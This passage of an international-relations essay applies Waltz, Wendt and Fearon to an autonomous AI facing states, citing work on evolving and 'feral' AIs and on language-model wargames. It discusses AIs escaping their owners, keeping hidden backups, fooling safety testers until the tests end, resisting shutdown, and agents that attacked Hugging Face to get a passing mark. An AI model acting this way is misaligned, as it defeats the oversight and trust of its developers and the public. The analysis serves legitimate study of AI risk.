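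These powers had rivals, suffered losses and had plenty of time to copy one another. Phillips and Sharman attribute the lasting differences between them largely to what each power wanted. The Mughals mainly wanted land and the taxes of the people who farmed it, while the Europeans mainly wanted to control sea routes and trade. Each could get much of what it wanted without taking it from the other. Both sides were also used to layered authority, so a company could govern a port while acknowledging an emperor above it. Since the Europeans were weak on land, they needed the permission of local rulers and the help of local merchants.

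The English East India Company went to war with the Mughal Empire in 1686 and lost. It begged the emperor's pardon, paid a fine and went back to trading. A unit that loses can therefore survive by accepting a lower position, without copying the winner.

The arrangement broke down as the company's aims changed. After its victory at Plassey in 1757, the company gained control of Bengal, and in 1765 it gained the right to collect the province's taxes. It now competed with Indian rulers for the same land and revenue, and it became more like a territorial government. In 1858 the British crown took over its rule in India.

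A defender of Waltz could reply that the units did eventually converge, though three centuries is a long delay for a theory that relies on competitive pressure. He could also say that the Mughals and the companies were outside each other's immediate arena, as Waltz says of Britain and Prussia. This reply is reasonable if one can identify the arena in advance, perhaps by asking whether the units want the same things. If one draws its boundaries only after seeing which units have converged, no evidence can count against the theory.

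An autonomous AI might resemble the company in its early years. It has no use for farmland or taxpayers, and a government has no use for most of the theorems the AI wants to prove. They could coexist for a long time without becoming alike. But both need electricity. If the AI used 1% of a country's supply, the government might be content to sell it the power, but at 40% they would compete for something neither could give up. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports a similar warning from researchers that a self-replicating AI would sooner or later divert resources people need to survive.

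### What competition could do to a single AI

If only one autonomous AI exists, elimination cannot make AIs resemble states. States might destroy it, but that would restore a system of like units only by removing the unlike one. Competition could make the AI resemble states only through imitation.

The AI might be exceptionally good at that. Chile took fifteen years after hiring Körner to introduce conscription. An AI could read every published military manual in a day and start reorganizing its drones that evening. It might also be able to alter its own design. Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research describes how AI systems that evolve could pass on acquired traits and improve themselves by design, without waiting for random mutations. After a defeat, such an AI could change how it made decisions, whereas a government would usually have to retrain or replace its officials.

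However, an AI that can change quickly would not necessarily become more like a state. Copying a rival's successful practice helps only if it would also work for the copier. An AI could copy a state's air defences, fuel reserves and intelligence service, but it has no population to conscript. Competition would probably make the AI and states more alike in how they protected themselves, but it would give the AI little reason to provide public services such as schooling.

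Losses might also affect an AI differently from a firm or a state. A bakery that goes bankrupt cannot learn from its failure. An AI that kept a hidden backup could lose all its working machines, restore itself, and try another strategy, so it would learn more from defeat than any conquered state could. But if backups made defeats easy to recover from, the AI would have less reason to copy the enemies that beat it.

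### Selection by developers and customers

Long before an AI became independent, competition of another kind would have shaped it. Developers decide which models to build on, and customers decide which ones earn money. In 2023, Hendrycks argued that this process is a form of natural selection and will favour selfish AIs, meaning those that spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. He started from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin had set out for evolution by natural selection:

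- Individuals differ from one another.
- Some kinds survive and reproduce better than others.
- Offspring tend to resemble their parents.

AI systems meet these conditions, since developers make many different models, keep the successful ones and base new models on them. Hendrycks expects companies and armies under competitive pressure to adopt whatever works best. An AI willing to deceive people or break rules has more options than one that isn't, so it will often do better. He thinks altruism evolves only under special conditions, such as kinship, that are unlikely to hold between advanced AIs and humans. New generations of AI can also follow one another quickly, which leaves people little time to notice a bad trend.

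The philosophers Boudry and Friederich give the strongest reply in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too, and breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by refusing to breed from those that bite. Hendrycks's conclusion depends on selection being blind, as it is in the wild, whereas people still decide which AIs to copy and which to discard. Boudry and Friederich call this domestication, and the traits it favours depend on what the breeders want. It does not guarantee safety, since breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army might develop a very lethal AI while keeping full control of its reproduction.

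They also deny that competition between firms must make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines they do not trust and regulators enforce standards. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements that followed helped bankrupt it. Nuclear power has become safer too.

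However, these examples all come from inside a hierarchy. Courts made Pan Am pay, and regulators can close an unsafe reactor. No comparable authority governs competition between states. In the same decades that engineers improved reactor safety, the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. Boudry and Friederich give good reason to doubt that commercial competition will produce selfish AIs, but their argument is weaker for an AI that governments develop to use against one another.

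Whether domestication works also depends on how well breeders can see what they are selecting. Suppose 1% of a large collection of models are selfish and the rest are obedient, and the selfish ones earn 10% more because they cheat when it pays. If developers copy models in proportion to their earnings, the ratio of selfish to obedient models rises by 10% each generation. After 50 generations, about 54% of the models are selfish.

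Now suppose testers find and delete some of the selfish models in every generation:

deleting one in ten: 1.1 × 0.90 = 0.99, so the selfish share slowly shrinks

deleting one in twenty: 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045, so it reaches about 45% after 100 generations

In this example, the testers must catch at least one selfish model in eleven to stop the share from growing. They may miss even that many, because a selfish model that understands the tests has a reason to behave well until they are over. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a model must already be selfish before it can decide to hide its selfishness, so deception cannot explain how the selfishness arose. They are right, but the selfishness need not have arisen by selection. It could have arisen for the reasons given in the argument for instrumental convergence, which they set aside, and selection would then only have to preserve it.

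#### The 2026 dispute over evolving AI

A later exchange concerned how close AI is to escaping domestication. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction and define success, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from open environments. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes their suggestion that AI complex enough to evolve further complexity may be a more important milestone than AI with human-level abilities. If they are right, an AI could face harsh competition while still less capable than a person.

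Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thinks Müller, Steels and Szathmáry exaggerate how near it is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they appeal to the principle that a lack of certainty should not delay precautions against irreversible damage. They also argue that, as systems grow more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour without understanding their inner workings. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing genetics. But an AI, unlike a dog, might know that it is being bred.

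Boudry thinks current models want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them. In his view, a deployed model that deceives someone has nothing at stake, because the deception does not affect whether the model spreads. This overlooks selection before deployment. If developers release the version that passes a safety test and retrain the one that fails, fooling the testers affects which version spreads, even if neither version wants to spread.

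The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 provide some evidence for each side. They pursued a passing mark by methods that OpenAI did not want, so it is hard to treat their conduct as simply what their developers programmed. But OpenAI still controlled their reproduction, because it decided which models to keep running and which to train further.

Rana and Singh (2026) point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need a measurable way to tell when a system's ability to evolve is great enough to justify such controls. We would need a similar measure to tell when selection by customers has given way to something more like competition among states.

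#### Selection after independence

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that "feral" AIs, which copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing power and money, might well become aggressive and resist being switched off after many generations. An autonomous AI is no longer bred by humans, so this concession may seem to settle the matter in Hendrycks's favour.

Competition makes unlike units converge only if there are many competing AIs. With a single coherent AI, there are no variants to select among. Boudry and Friederich add that an intelligent AI might plan its own changes, which would not be blind selection either. It could decide to remain gentle, or become ruthless, for reasons of its own. If its copies began to change independently and compete for processors, there would be several units, and selection could return, with the copies that took the most processors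 spreading.

How an AI became independent would also affect its character. Suppose developers make 999 of every 1,000 models obedient. A model that escapes its owners is unlikely to be typical of the thousand, because obedient models do not usually try to leave. So even if domestication works on almost all models, we could still know little about the AI that states would have to face.

States hardly evolve in the biological sense. Boudry and Friederich class empires and human societies as marginal cases of natural selection because they grow or shrink according to their success without clearly reproducing. If AIs could copy themselves freely, Waltz's mechanism might work more strongly on them than it has on states. But it would make them resemble the most successful AI, which need not be much like a state.

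### States that copy an AI

States could also become more like the AI. Hendrycks expects economic or national competition to drive people to hand over more and more decisions to AI systems. Suppose the AI's drones can change their plan of attack every minute, while a government's air defence must wait half an hour for ministers to approve each response. After heavy losses one night, the government lets its own AI direct the air defence. Its neighbours, who fear the government as well as the AI, do the same. Each government might prefer to keep ministers in charge, but none wants to be the only one slowed down by waiting for their approval.

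If Resende-Santos's cases are a guide, the most threatened states would be the first to hand their defences over to machines. A government that could expect an attack within minutes would do so sooner than one protected by an ocean. Nuclear powers might have reason to hold back, because a machine's mistake could start a catastrophic war and because weapons hidden on submarines give them time to think. Copying might therefore go much further in drone warfare than in decisions about nuclear weapons.

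Boudry expects something similar even though he doubts that AIs will develop drives of their own. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and he thinks people would need domesticated AIs to hunt down any feral ones. States that followed this advice would become more like the AIs they were fighting.

This would not make them the same kind of unit. A state whose air defence runs on an AI that it commands has acquired a new capability, as Chile did when it adopted German methods, and it still has citizens to govern. The change would go deeper if ministers could no longer overrule the AI, or could do so only by leaving the country defenceless. The state would still have its courts, its taxes and its seat at the United Nations, all of which an autonomous AI lacks, but it would no longer clearly decide for itself how to cope with its problems, as an autonomous AI does.

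Governments that copy a rival's methods usually need help from someone who already knows them, and that person may have plans of his own. When Chile's Congress rebelled against the president in 1891, Körner joined the rebels and helped them defeat the government's army.

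## Socialization, and what experiments with AI agents show

Competition better explains why Chile's army copied German drill than why it copied German helmets. Waltz explains resemblances like the helmets with a second mechanism, socialization. Units that regularly deal with one another settle into the same practices, and a newcomer usually finds it easiest to follow them. An autonomous AI would be an unusual newcomer because it would have read a great deal about how powers treat one another before dealing with any of them.

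### How the Bolsheviks learned diplomacy

In *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz begins his account of socialization with small groups. A group praises members who keep to its customs and ridicules those who don't. The people it ridicules either conform or leave, and both outcomes make the group more uniform. Waltz concludes that the members of a society differ more than their behaviour does. For example, a man may think neckties are absurd and still wear one to work.

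Waltz tests this on Soviet Russia, a state that had strong reasons not to conform. The Bolsheviks took power in November 1917 expecting revolutions across Europe and saw little point in ordinary diplomacy. They published the secret treaties of the tsar's government. Leon Trotsky, their first commissar for foreign affairs, said he would issue some revolutionary proclamations and then "close up the joint". Yet in 1922 the Soviet government sent a delegation to an international conference at Genoa. Lenin advised its leader, Georgy Chicherin, to avoid big words. Chicherin, who dressed and talked like a traditional diplomat, came away with a treaty with Germany, another outcast at the time.

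Not all of this change was socialization. In February 1918, Trotsky tried to end the war with Germany by announcing that Russia would neither fight nor sign a peace. The German army kept advancing, and within weeks the Bolsheviks signed a treaty that gave up Poland, Ukraine and the Baltic provinces. A government that drops its principles after such a loss has learned from defeat, and Waltz mentions competitive pressure in explaining the Soviet change. Genoa is better evidence for socialization. By then the civil war was largely over, and the Soviet government mainly wanted trade and loans, which other governments were more willing to offer to people who behaved like diplomats.

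The Bolsheviks also changed their conduct more than their aims. In 1919 they founded the Communist International to promote revolution abroad, and it lasted until 1943. For two decades, the Soviet government signed trade agreements with other states while supporting parties that wanted to overthrow those states' governments. This does not contradict Waltz, who is explaining conduct, not aims. States might socialize an AI just as superficially. It could appoint ambassadors and keep its treaties for as long as it needed foreign chips, without changing its aims.

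Waltz says little about how states teach a newcomer. Cameron Thies's *State Socialization and Structural Realism* (2010) fills this gap with role theory, which sociologists use to explain how people come to act as parents or doctors. A state tries out a role, other states accept or reject it, and the state adjusts. Which roles it can keep depends on whether it is a newcomer or a small, major or great power. For example, the United States declared itself neutral in the war between Britain and France in 1793, but it had hardly any warships and could not make them respect that role. Both seized its merchant ships, and in 1798 it set up a navy department.

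An AI could be a newcomer and a great power at once. States would then struggle to socialize it through punishment, because it could retaliate. They might also refuse to give it any role. The Bolsheviks could become diplomats because other governments were used to dealing with a Russian state, whatever they thought of its new rulers. No foreign ministry is set up to deal with an independent AI.

### Wendt's rival account

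In *Anarchy is what States Make of it*, Alexander Wendt (1992) accepts that today's states practise self-help but denies that anarchy alone explains it. He points out that Waltz's description of structure does not predict whether two states will be friends or enemies. Canada and Cuba are both weaker neighbours of the United States, but American military power means different things to them. Soviet missiles alarmed Americans in a way that British missiles did not. Wendt attributes the difference to the expectations states have formed by dealing with one another.

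Wendt describes three kinds of anarchy, none of which has an authority above the states. In a competitive system, each state regards another's gain as its own loss. In an individualistic system, states look after their own security and are indifferent to everyone else's. In a cooperative system, each state treats the security of the others as its own responsibility. Self-help describes the first two but not the third, so in his view it cannot follow from anarchy alone.

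Wendt also thinks that when states interact, socialization can change what they want and what they think they are, whereas Waltz's two mechanisms change only what they do. In Waltz's account, Soviet diplomats learned to restrain what they said at conferences. If Wendt is right, a Soviet state that others had treated as a normal power for long enough might have come to want what normal powers want.

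Before they interact, Wendt's states have only their physical make-up, including their capabilities, and a wish to preserve it. His argument therefore accepts that states want to survive. A newly independent AI could also strongly want to survive without yet having a view on whether that required weakening a state such as France.

### First contact

Wendt thinks we would not assume an attack was coming if an alien civilization made contact. We would be highly alert, but what we did next would depend on what the aliens did first. If they arrived with a thousand spaceships and destroyed New York, we would treat them as enemies. If they arrived in one ship and seemed to say that they came in peace, we would probably try to reassure them in return, because attacking at once could make them enemies for no good reason.

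Governments would meet a newly independent AI in much the same circumstances. Neither side would have an authority to turn to, and neither would have dealt with the other as an independent power. Governments would respond differently to an AI that began by offering to pay for its electricity than to one that began by blacking out a city. In Wendt's account, each side interprets the other's first gesture and responds, and each response creates further expectations. The two sides will teach each other self-help if both keep acting in ways the other finds threatening, but they may learn a different way of dealing with each other if they keep offering reassurance.

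Realists would reply that a mistake could be fatal. The single spaceship might be a scout, and even sincere visitors might change their minds after seeing the planet. Mearsheimer's argument from uncertainty applies to aliens at least as well as to Germany. Wendt answers that fatal mistakes are possible within any society too, and that people act on probabilities and could not live together if they always acted on the worst case.

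Acting on probabilities can still lead to arming. Suppose that leaving a hostile AI alone would cost a government 95 units, and that arming against a friendly one would cost 5, partly because this might turn it into an enemy. The other two combinations cost nothing. If the chance that the AI is hostile is p, the average costs are:

leaving it alone: 95 × p

arming: 5 × (1 − p)

These are equal when p is 5%, so a government that thinks hostility is less likely should leave the AI alone. If a hostile AI could do ten times as much damage, the threshold falls to about 0.5%, and hardly any government could be that confident about something it had never dealt with. But provoking such an AI might also do ten times as much damage, which would bring the threshold back to 5%. The realist reply is therefore strongest when arming is unlikely to provoke anyone, for instance when a government can arm in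 secret.

Wendt's account is harder to apply to an AI than to another state. He says that observers judge a gesture partly by its physical features and partly by what they would mean if they made it themselves. Judging others by oneself works tolerably well between governments. But if an AI suddenly brought a thousand spare machines into service, a government might think it was mobilizing when it was only working on a mathematical problem. The AI could misread governments too, though less often, because it would have read so much about them. It would also know which gestures people find reassuring, and could easily say that its intentions were peaceful whether or not they were.

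Wendt accepts that a single aggressor can force everyone else into power politics: "One predator will best a hundred pacifists". The damage it does depends on how much the others already trust one another. States with a strong common identity would defend any member it attacked, while states that distrusted one another would form a shaky alliance and might fall out once the predator was gone. Better treatment might cure aggression caused by earlier mistreatment, but if the aggression comes from within the predator, others can only defeat it or wait for it to change. If the argument for instrumental convergence is right, an AI's aggression would come from within, since its goals would make it seek power however kindly anyone treated it. But mistreatment might be the source if an AI became aggressive after governments had spent months trying to delete it.

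### Training as a first socialization

An AI would have learned a great deal about humans before dealing with them, whereas Wendt's aliens and humans know nothing about each other. Most current AI agents run on language models, which first learn to predict text by training on a vast collection of human writing, including Thucydides, histories of the Cold War, and many stories in which humans fight machines. Developers then train the model further, often by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer.

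Learning from text is hardly socialization in Waltz's sense, since nobody responds to what the model does. Later training comes closer, because raters praise some conduct and discourage other conduct. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) calls this "pre-enforcement". Older multi-agent systems often penalized an agent after it broke a rule, whereas training biases a language model, before it meets another agent, against producing harmful or uncooperative text.

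However, raters teach a model to be a good assistant, and an assistant works for somebody, so they are socializing the model into a hierarchy. If it later escaped everyone's command, it would bring an assistant's habits into anarchy, where they might serve it badly or wear off.

Language models can also socialize one another. *Contemporary Agent Technology* mentions studies in which populations of agents settled on shared conventions with nobody in charge. Some developed a strong bias towards one convention even though the individual agents had no preference. This is close to what Waltz says about groups, and it suggests that his mechanism can work on things that are not people or states, although agreeing on a convention is much easier than agreeing to disarm.

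An AI's conduct is hard to interpret because of what it has already read. An AI that armed on its first day of independence might be responding to anarchy, as Waltz would say, or it might be doing what it had read that great powers do. In the second case, structural realism would make a correct prediction partly because Waltz and Mearsheimer had published it. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which had models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland and Russia in a dispute over Greenland, acknowledges this problem. The paper explains that the simulation recovers patterns in the training data of how people expect a Danish prime minister to behave, and that a model playing Denmark does not think like one.

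### The first simulations

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of invented nations, while another model described the consequences of their decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that all five showed a statistically significant initial escalation. Peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones, but most of the models occasionally took extreme actions, including launching nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) adds that some models fell into arms races and that the escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. A structural realist would expect arms races, but sudden escalation without a pattern is harder to attribute to structure.

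*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested Hobbes's theory instead of Waltz's. Each day, agents whose main goal was survival chose whether to farm, trade or fight over food and land. At first they fought freely. Later they submitted to a common ruler and lived in peace, much as Hobbes said people would. The agents created their own authority, which few experiments allow. But Hobbes's account is among the most famous in political thought, and a model trained on many versions of it may simply have reproduced it.

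All these models are several generations old, so their results are better evidence about the method than about what a current AI would do.

### Advice to real countries

For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues asked seven models from 2024 for advice instead of having them play a game. Experts wrote 400 short scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and the researchers varied the countries in them to produce 66,473 questions for the models.

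The models differed most over escalation. Qwen2 72B and the smaller Llama 3.1 model recommended force much more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the options also included threatening force, the smaller Llama model chose actual force about 26 percentage points more often than a larger Llama model. The models differed much less over cooperation, which every model recommended to each of five major countries more than 75% of the time.

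On alliances, all seven models recommended balancing most often, as Waltz would, and usually recommended power maximization least often. The study's design produced much of this apparent support for defensive realism, as Jensen and colleagues acknowledge. Every alliance question paired balancing with one of three alternatives: joining the stronger power, leaving others to do the balancing, or seeking dominance. A model choosing at random would have picked balancing half the time and each alternative about a sixth of the time, if the alternatives appeared equally often.

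In questions with two options, three of the models advised the United States and Britain to use force more than half the time. No model did so for China, Russia or India. The results hardly changed when Jensen and colleagues used only the scenarios that all five countries shared. A country's strength, which Waltz would expect to affect the advice it gets, cannot explain why Britain got more forceful advice than China. The models seem to have learned something about what each country is like or, since all the questions were in English, about what English-language writers think it is like.

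A model's advice can also change with the wording of a question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* therefore repeats each question, shuffles the answers, and adds framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios. If one such sentence could reverse a model's advice, it would be hard to attribute a settled view about war to the model.

### Nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games, which lasted 329 turns in all. On each turn, both players simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, to represent accidents.

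At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Threats seldom worked, since the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level action. Eight of the options were concessions of various sizes. No model ever chose one, however badly it was losing, and the mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting line.

The models never gave anything up, and in this respect they behaved unlike Waltz's states. A unit that put survival above everything else would sometimes retreat, as the Bolsheviks did in 1918 when they gave up a large part of Russia because they thought their government would not otherwise survive. Payne suggests that training may have made surrender hard to learn, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

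GPT-5.2 provides the most direct evidence about socialization. In games without a deadline, it usually announced restraint and then showed it, and it lost all four of its games against the other models. In one game, it wrote that its opponent was "interpreting restraint as weakness", but it continued to show restraint. Although some of these games lasted 40 turns, it did not learn from its opponents. In games with a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won six out of eight.

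Payne suspects that training made GPT-5.2 avoid escalation unless it faced certain defeat. If so, training influenced its behavior more than its opponents did. He notes that he cannot prove this from outside OpenAI, and that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not have caused the whole change.

Payne concludes that the players' character mattered more than structure. In a scenario about the credibility of an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear war, and their game ended after 16 turns. GPT-5.2 also lost games in which it had the larger nuclear arsenal. Payne regards this as a challenge to structural realism, which he takes to predict that the stronger side will prevail and that states of similar strength will behave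 alike.

This conclusion is too strong. Waltz does not claim that the stronger side wins every contest, and he discusses the American failure in Vietnam in the book that sets out his theory. He leaves the explanation of particular crises to other theories. Payne also built some of the character into the game by describing one leader as unpredictable in his instructions. Three models and 21 games do not provide a long-run pattern for a theory of the system to explain. But his results do count against some realists' view that anyone in the same position would do much the same thing.

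### The same model in different situations

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) comes closer to testing Waltz because it kept the model fixed and changed its situation. The experiment used GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Sonnet model from Anthropic and a Gemini model from Google. Two copies of a model played each other. In every period, each copy either attacked or did nothing, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. The instructions ranked the outcomes from best to worst: attacking a player who did nothing, peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing.

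He then changed one feature at a time. One version added a third player. Another told the players that the game would last exactly ten periods. Ten was the maximum in every version, but players in the other versions did not know this. The last version let players send each other messages. Each model played each version 20 times, for 320 games in total. The table gives the share of games that ended in war. The figures for individual models are calculated from the averages and differences he reports.

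| Model | Two players | Three players | Known end | Messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

Both the model and the situation affect whether the agents go to war. In the basic game, Sonnet never attacked, while GPT-5 nearly always ended up at war. But when the players knew when the game would end, even Sonnet went to war every time.

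The rise in war with three players supports Waltz's view that two great powers are safer than several. But part of it is simple arithmetic, because one more player is one more that might attack. GPT-5 Mini's 75% is what one would expect if each player attacked half the time:

two players: 1 − 0.5² = 75%

three players: 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

The actual figure for three players was 95%. The same calculation for each model gives an average of about 71%, whereas Chupilkin found 81.3%. So the third player made the others more warlike, but at least a third of the increase would have happened anyway. Most of the rest comes from Sonnet, whose wars the calculation does not explain at all.

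Fewer wars broke out when the players could send messages, but the whole reduction came in the first period, before they could read any. War broke out in that period in 51 of the 80 basic games and in 33 of the 80 games with messages. Only one war began later in each version. Chupilkin thinks the messages helped the players to build trust, and some of them read that way. One copy of GPT-5 proposed that anyone planning to attack should announce it a round in advance. Wendt might welcome this as two strangers talking themselves out of self-help. Given the timing, though, knowing that they would be able to talk was apparently enough to make the players less likely to go to war, or else the mention of messages made the game look like one about cooperation.

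The early attacks also bear on Wendt's claim that strangers have no reason to expect hostility before the first gesture. In most of the basic games, a player attacked a stranger at once. GPT-5 reasoned, as a realist would, that attacking would protect it from the worst outcome. Wendt could fairly object that Chupilkin had already told the players in the instructions that a successful surprise attack was their best possible outcome. The players therefore started with predatory interests and did not have to learn them from each other.

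Training matters even when the model stays the same. In the version with a known end, Gemini's output included a plan to use backward induction, a standard method in game theory. Attacking is best in the last period, so there is no point in keeping the peace in the period before it, and so on back to the beginning. The same logic applies to people, but in similar games they often cooperate until close to the end. The models may have gone to war so reliably because their training data included textbook game theory.

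### Adding an authority

Chupilkin changed the number of players, what they knew and whether they could talk, but he never added an authority that could protect them or punish an attacker. Because every game took place under anarchy, his experiment can show how models behave under different kinds of anarchy, but not how anarchy itself affects them.

The experiment shows that anarchy alone cannot account for distrust. In the basic game, Sonnet never went to war and GPT-5 nearly always did, although neither had an authority above it.

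Other researchers have studied authority and rules among AI agents in settings that don't involve states. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), for example, examines how language-model agents behave in hierarchical games.

*Artificial Institutions* (2026) reports that changing the rules of interaction altered collective results even when the agents' identities, preferences and payoff instructions stayed the same. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes work by Syrnikov and colleagues in which agents colluded in simulated markets and only strict enforcement stopped them. It also warns that such studies often involve just two agents that interact in fixed ways and have little autonomy.

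In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents could choose between a group that punished members and a group that did not. In an earlier experiment of this kind, people increasingly moved to the group with punishment, even if they disliked it at first. The language models that reasoned at length tended to free-ride, taking the benefits of cooperation without contributing. An AI that reasons well may thus be less willing than people to give up self-help, though a game about sharing money is weak evidence for that.

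Agents' character can also make a difference when the setting stays the same. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) simulated a shared resource that agents could exhaust, and varied how many agents in each group were instructed to be altruistic. In a harsh environment, groups of the larger models lasted longer when they began with altruistic instructions. The instructions had the effect that Wendt expects from a history of good relations.

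To separate the effects of anarchy from those of training and instructions, an experimenter would have to vary all three. The same model, with the same stated interests, would play with and without an authority able to punish attacks. Another model, trained without any text about power politics, would play the same games. Some copies would act as themselves, since the behavior of a model playing a president mainly reflects what it has learned about presidents. No study described here combines these changes, and the second model would be the hardest to obtain. Developers could remove Thucydides and Waltz from its training text, but the rest would still describe similar conflicts in playgrounds, divorces and offices.

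## Bargaining between states and an AI that is built differently

The players in Chupilkin's games could attack or do nothing, but they could not divide what they were fighting over, as governments usually can. Two states that want the same valley can split it, share its water, or agree that one will pay the other to give up its claim, and most disputes between states end in some such deal without a war. If an autonomous AI sought power as states do, how often it went to war would depend heavily on whether it and the states could make deals and keep them.

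### A deal that both sides prefer to war

In an early book, Waltz wrote that war occurs under anarchy "because there is nothing to prevent it". The political scientist James Fearon replies in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that anarchy explains why nobody stops two sides from fighting, but does not solve the main puzzle, which is why they fail to reach a deal that both would prefer to war. War destroys lives and wealth, so two sides that know roughly how a war would end could both do better by agreeing on something like that outcome beforehand.

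Suppose a government and an AI both want a supply of electricity worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. The AI has a 40% chance of winning, and the war would cost each side 10.

the AI's value for war: 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30

the government's value for war: 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50

The AI prefers any share above 30 to fighting. The government prefers any share above 50 to fighting, which leaves up to 50 for the AI. Any division that gives the AI between 30 and 50 is therefore better for both sides than war. The width of this range, 20, is the sum of the two costs. As with Poulshock's arithmetic, the result is the same whichever side is the machine.

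Fearon's result requires that there is a true chance of victory, that neither side enjoys gambling, and that the two sides can divide the prize. An AI might not meet the last condition. Suppose it wants to run one enormous experiment that needs at least 60 units of electricity, so it values 60 or more at 100 and anything less at nothing. War is still worth 30 to it on average, but the government will not give up more than 50 units, so no division satisfies both.

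The AI and the government could draw lots instead. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts, apparently to avoid wars between families. A draw that gave the AI a 40% chance of the whole supply would be worth 40 to the AI and 60 to the government, and both would prefer it to war. But whoever lost the draw could fight anyway. Robert Powell (2006) therefore argues that when rational states fight over something indivisible, the real problem is commitment.

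Fearon concludes that rational opponents fight for one of two main reasons. Either they have private information about their strength or resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they cannot trust each other to keep a bargain. Goldstein applies both reasons to AI. He thinks war between humans and AIs is especially likely because the AIs' capabilities would be hard to measure, power could shift rapidly, and the two sides would lack the usual stopping points that limit wars.

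### Capabilities that nobody can measure

Generals can judge an enemy's strength by counting its tanks and studying its last war, but an AI would have no past wars to study. Goldstein thinks the tests researchers now give AI systems would be a poor substitute, because there is no obvious way to convert a score on a multiple-choice exam into a chance of military victory. Developers also have little insight into how a trained model will pursue a goal, and models often behave unexpectedly in new surroundings. Even the effect of familiar weapons on an AI would be hard to assess, since a germ that could kill a city's population might do nothing to a data centre.

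The AI's chance of winning a war may be hard to estimate, but this prevents a deal only if the two sides' estimates differ enough. Suppose they are dividing something worth 100, and war would cost each side 10. If the AI puts its own chance at 40% and the government puts it at 10%, the AI expects 30 from war and the government expects 80. Those add up to 110, so no division satisfies both. With these costs, the bargaining range disappears once the AI rates its chance more than 20 percentage points higher than the government does.

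Goldstein expects disagreements of this kind because humans and AIs may analyse evidence very differently. He also thinks humans would be overconfident. People who had known AIs only as obedient tools might regard victory as certain and would then refuse to settle for less than 90.

The AI could tell the government how strong it is, but a weak AI would have the same reason to claim to be strong, so the government should not simply believe it. Proving its strength may also weaken the AI. Fearon explains that Russia badly underestimated the Japanese army before the war of 1904, and that Japan could not reveal how it planned to win without making victory less likely. An AI that had discovered a flaw in a country's power grid would be in a similar position, because engineers would repair the flaw as soon as the AI demonstrated it. A government, by contrast, can parade its tanks and still use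 them the next day. If an AI's strength consisted mostly of secret knowledge, it would have more trouble than most states in showing how strong it was.

Uncertainty about what an AI wants may be less of an obstacle to peace than uncertainty about how strong it is. *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström's (2024) survey of the mathematical theory, distinguishes private information about preferences from private information about strength. If everyone agrees that the AI has a 40% chance of winning, a mediator can propose giving 40% of what is in dispute to the AI and 60% to the government. Both will prefer this to war, however much or little each minds fighting. When strength is private, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. A strong AI would need a larger share to keep it from fighting, but if it could get one just by claiming to be strong, a weak AI would make the same claim. Only a demand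 that carries some risk of war can distinguish a strong AI from a weak one.

States could find it easier to bargain with an AI that has very strange goals but well-known capabilities than with one that wants exactly what states want but whose capabilities are unknown. This assumes that the AI wants more of something that can be divided and that neither side gains by striking first.

To reduce these errors, Goldstein recommends better tests of militarily relevant abilities, more research into the internal workings of models, war games involving AI, and AI systems that analyse data in ways closer to human reasoning. Governments could do much of this while AIs were still under someone's command. Testing an AI that was already autonomous would require its consent, and a strong performance might alarm the governments that had asked for the tests.

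### Rapid shifts in power

Even if both sides knew the odds of winning exactly, they could go to war if those odds were about to change. Suppose this year's resources are worth 100 and those of all later years total 900. In a war, each side loses 10 and the winner gets all the resources from that year on. The AI's chance of winning is 40% this year and will be 80% from next year on.

If humans attack now, they have a 60% chance of winning the whole 1,000:

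0.6 × 1,000 − 10 = 590

If they wait, the AI will be able to expect this much from a war next year:
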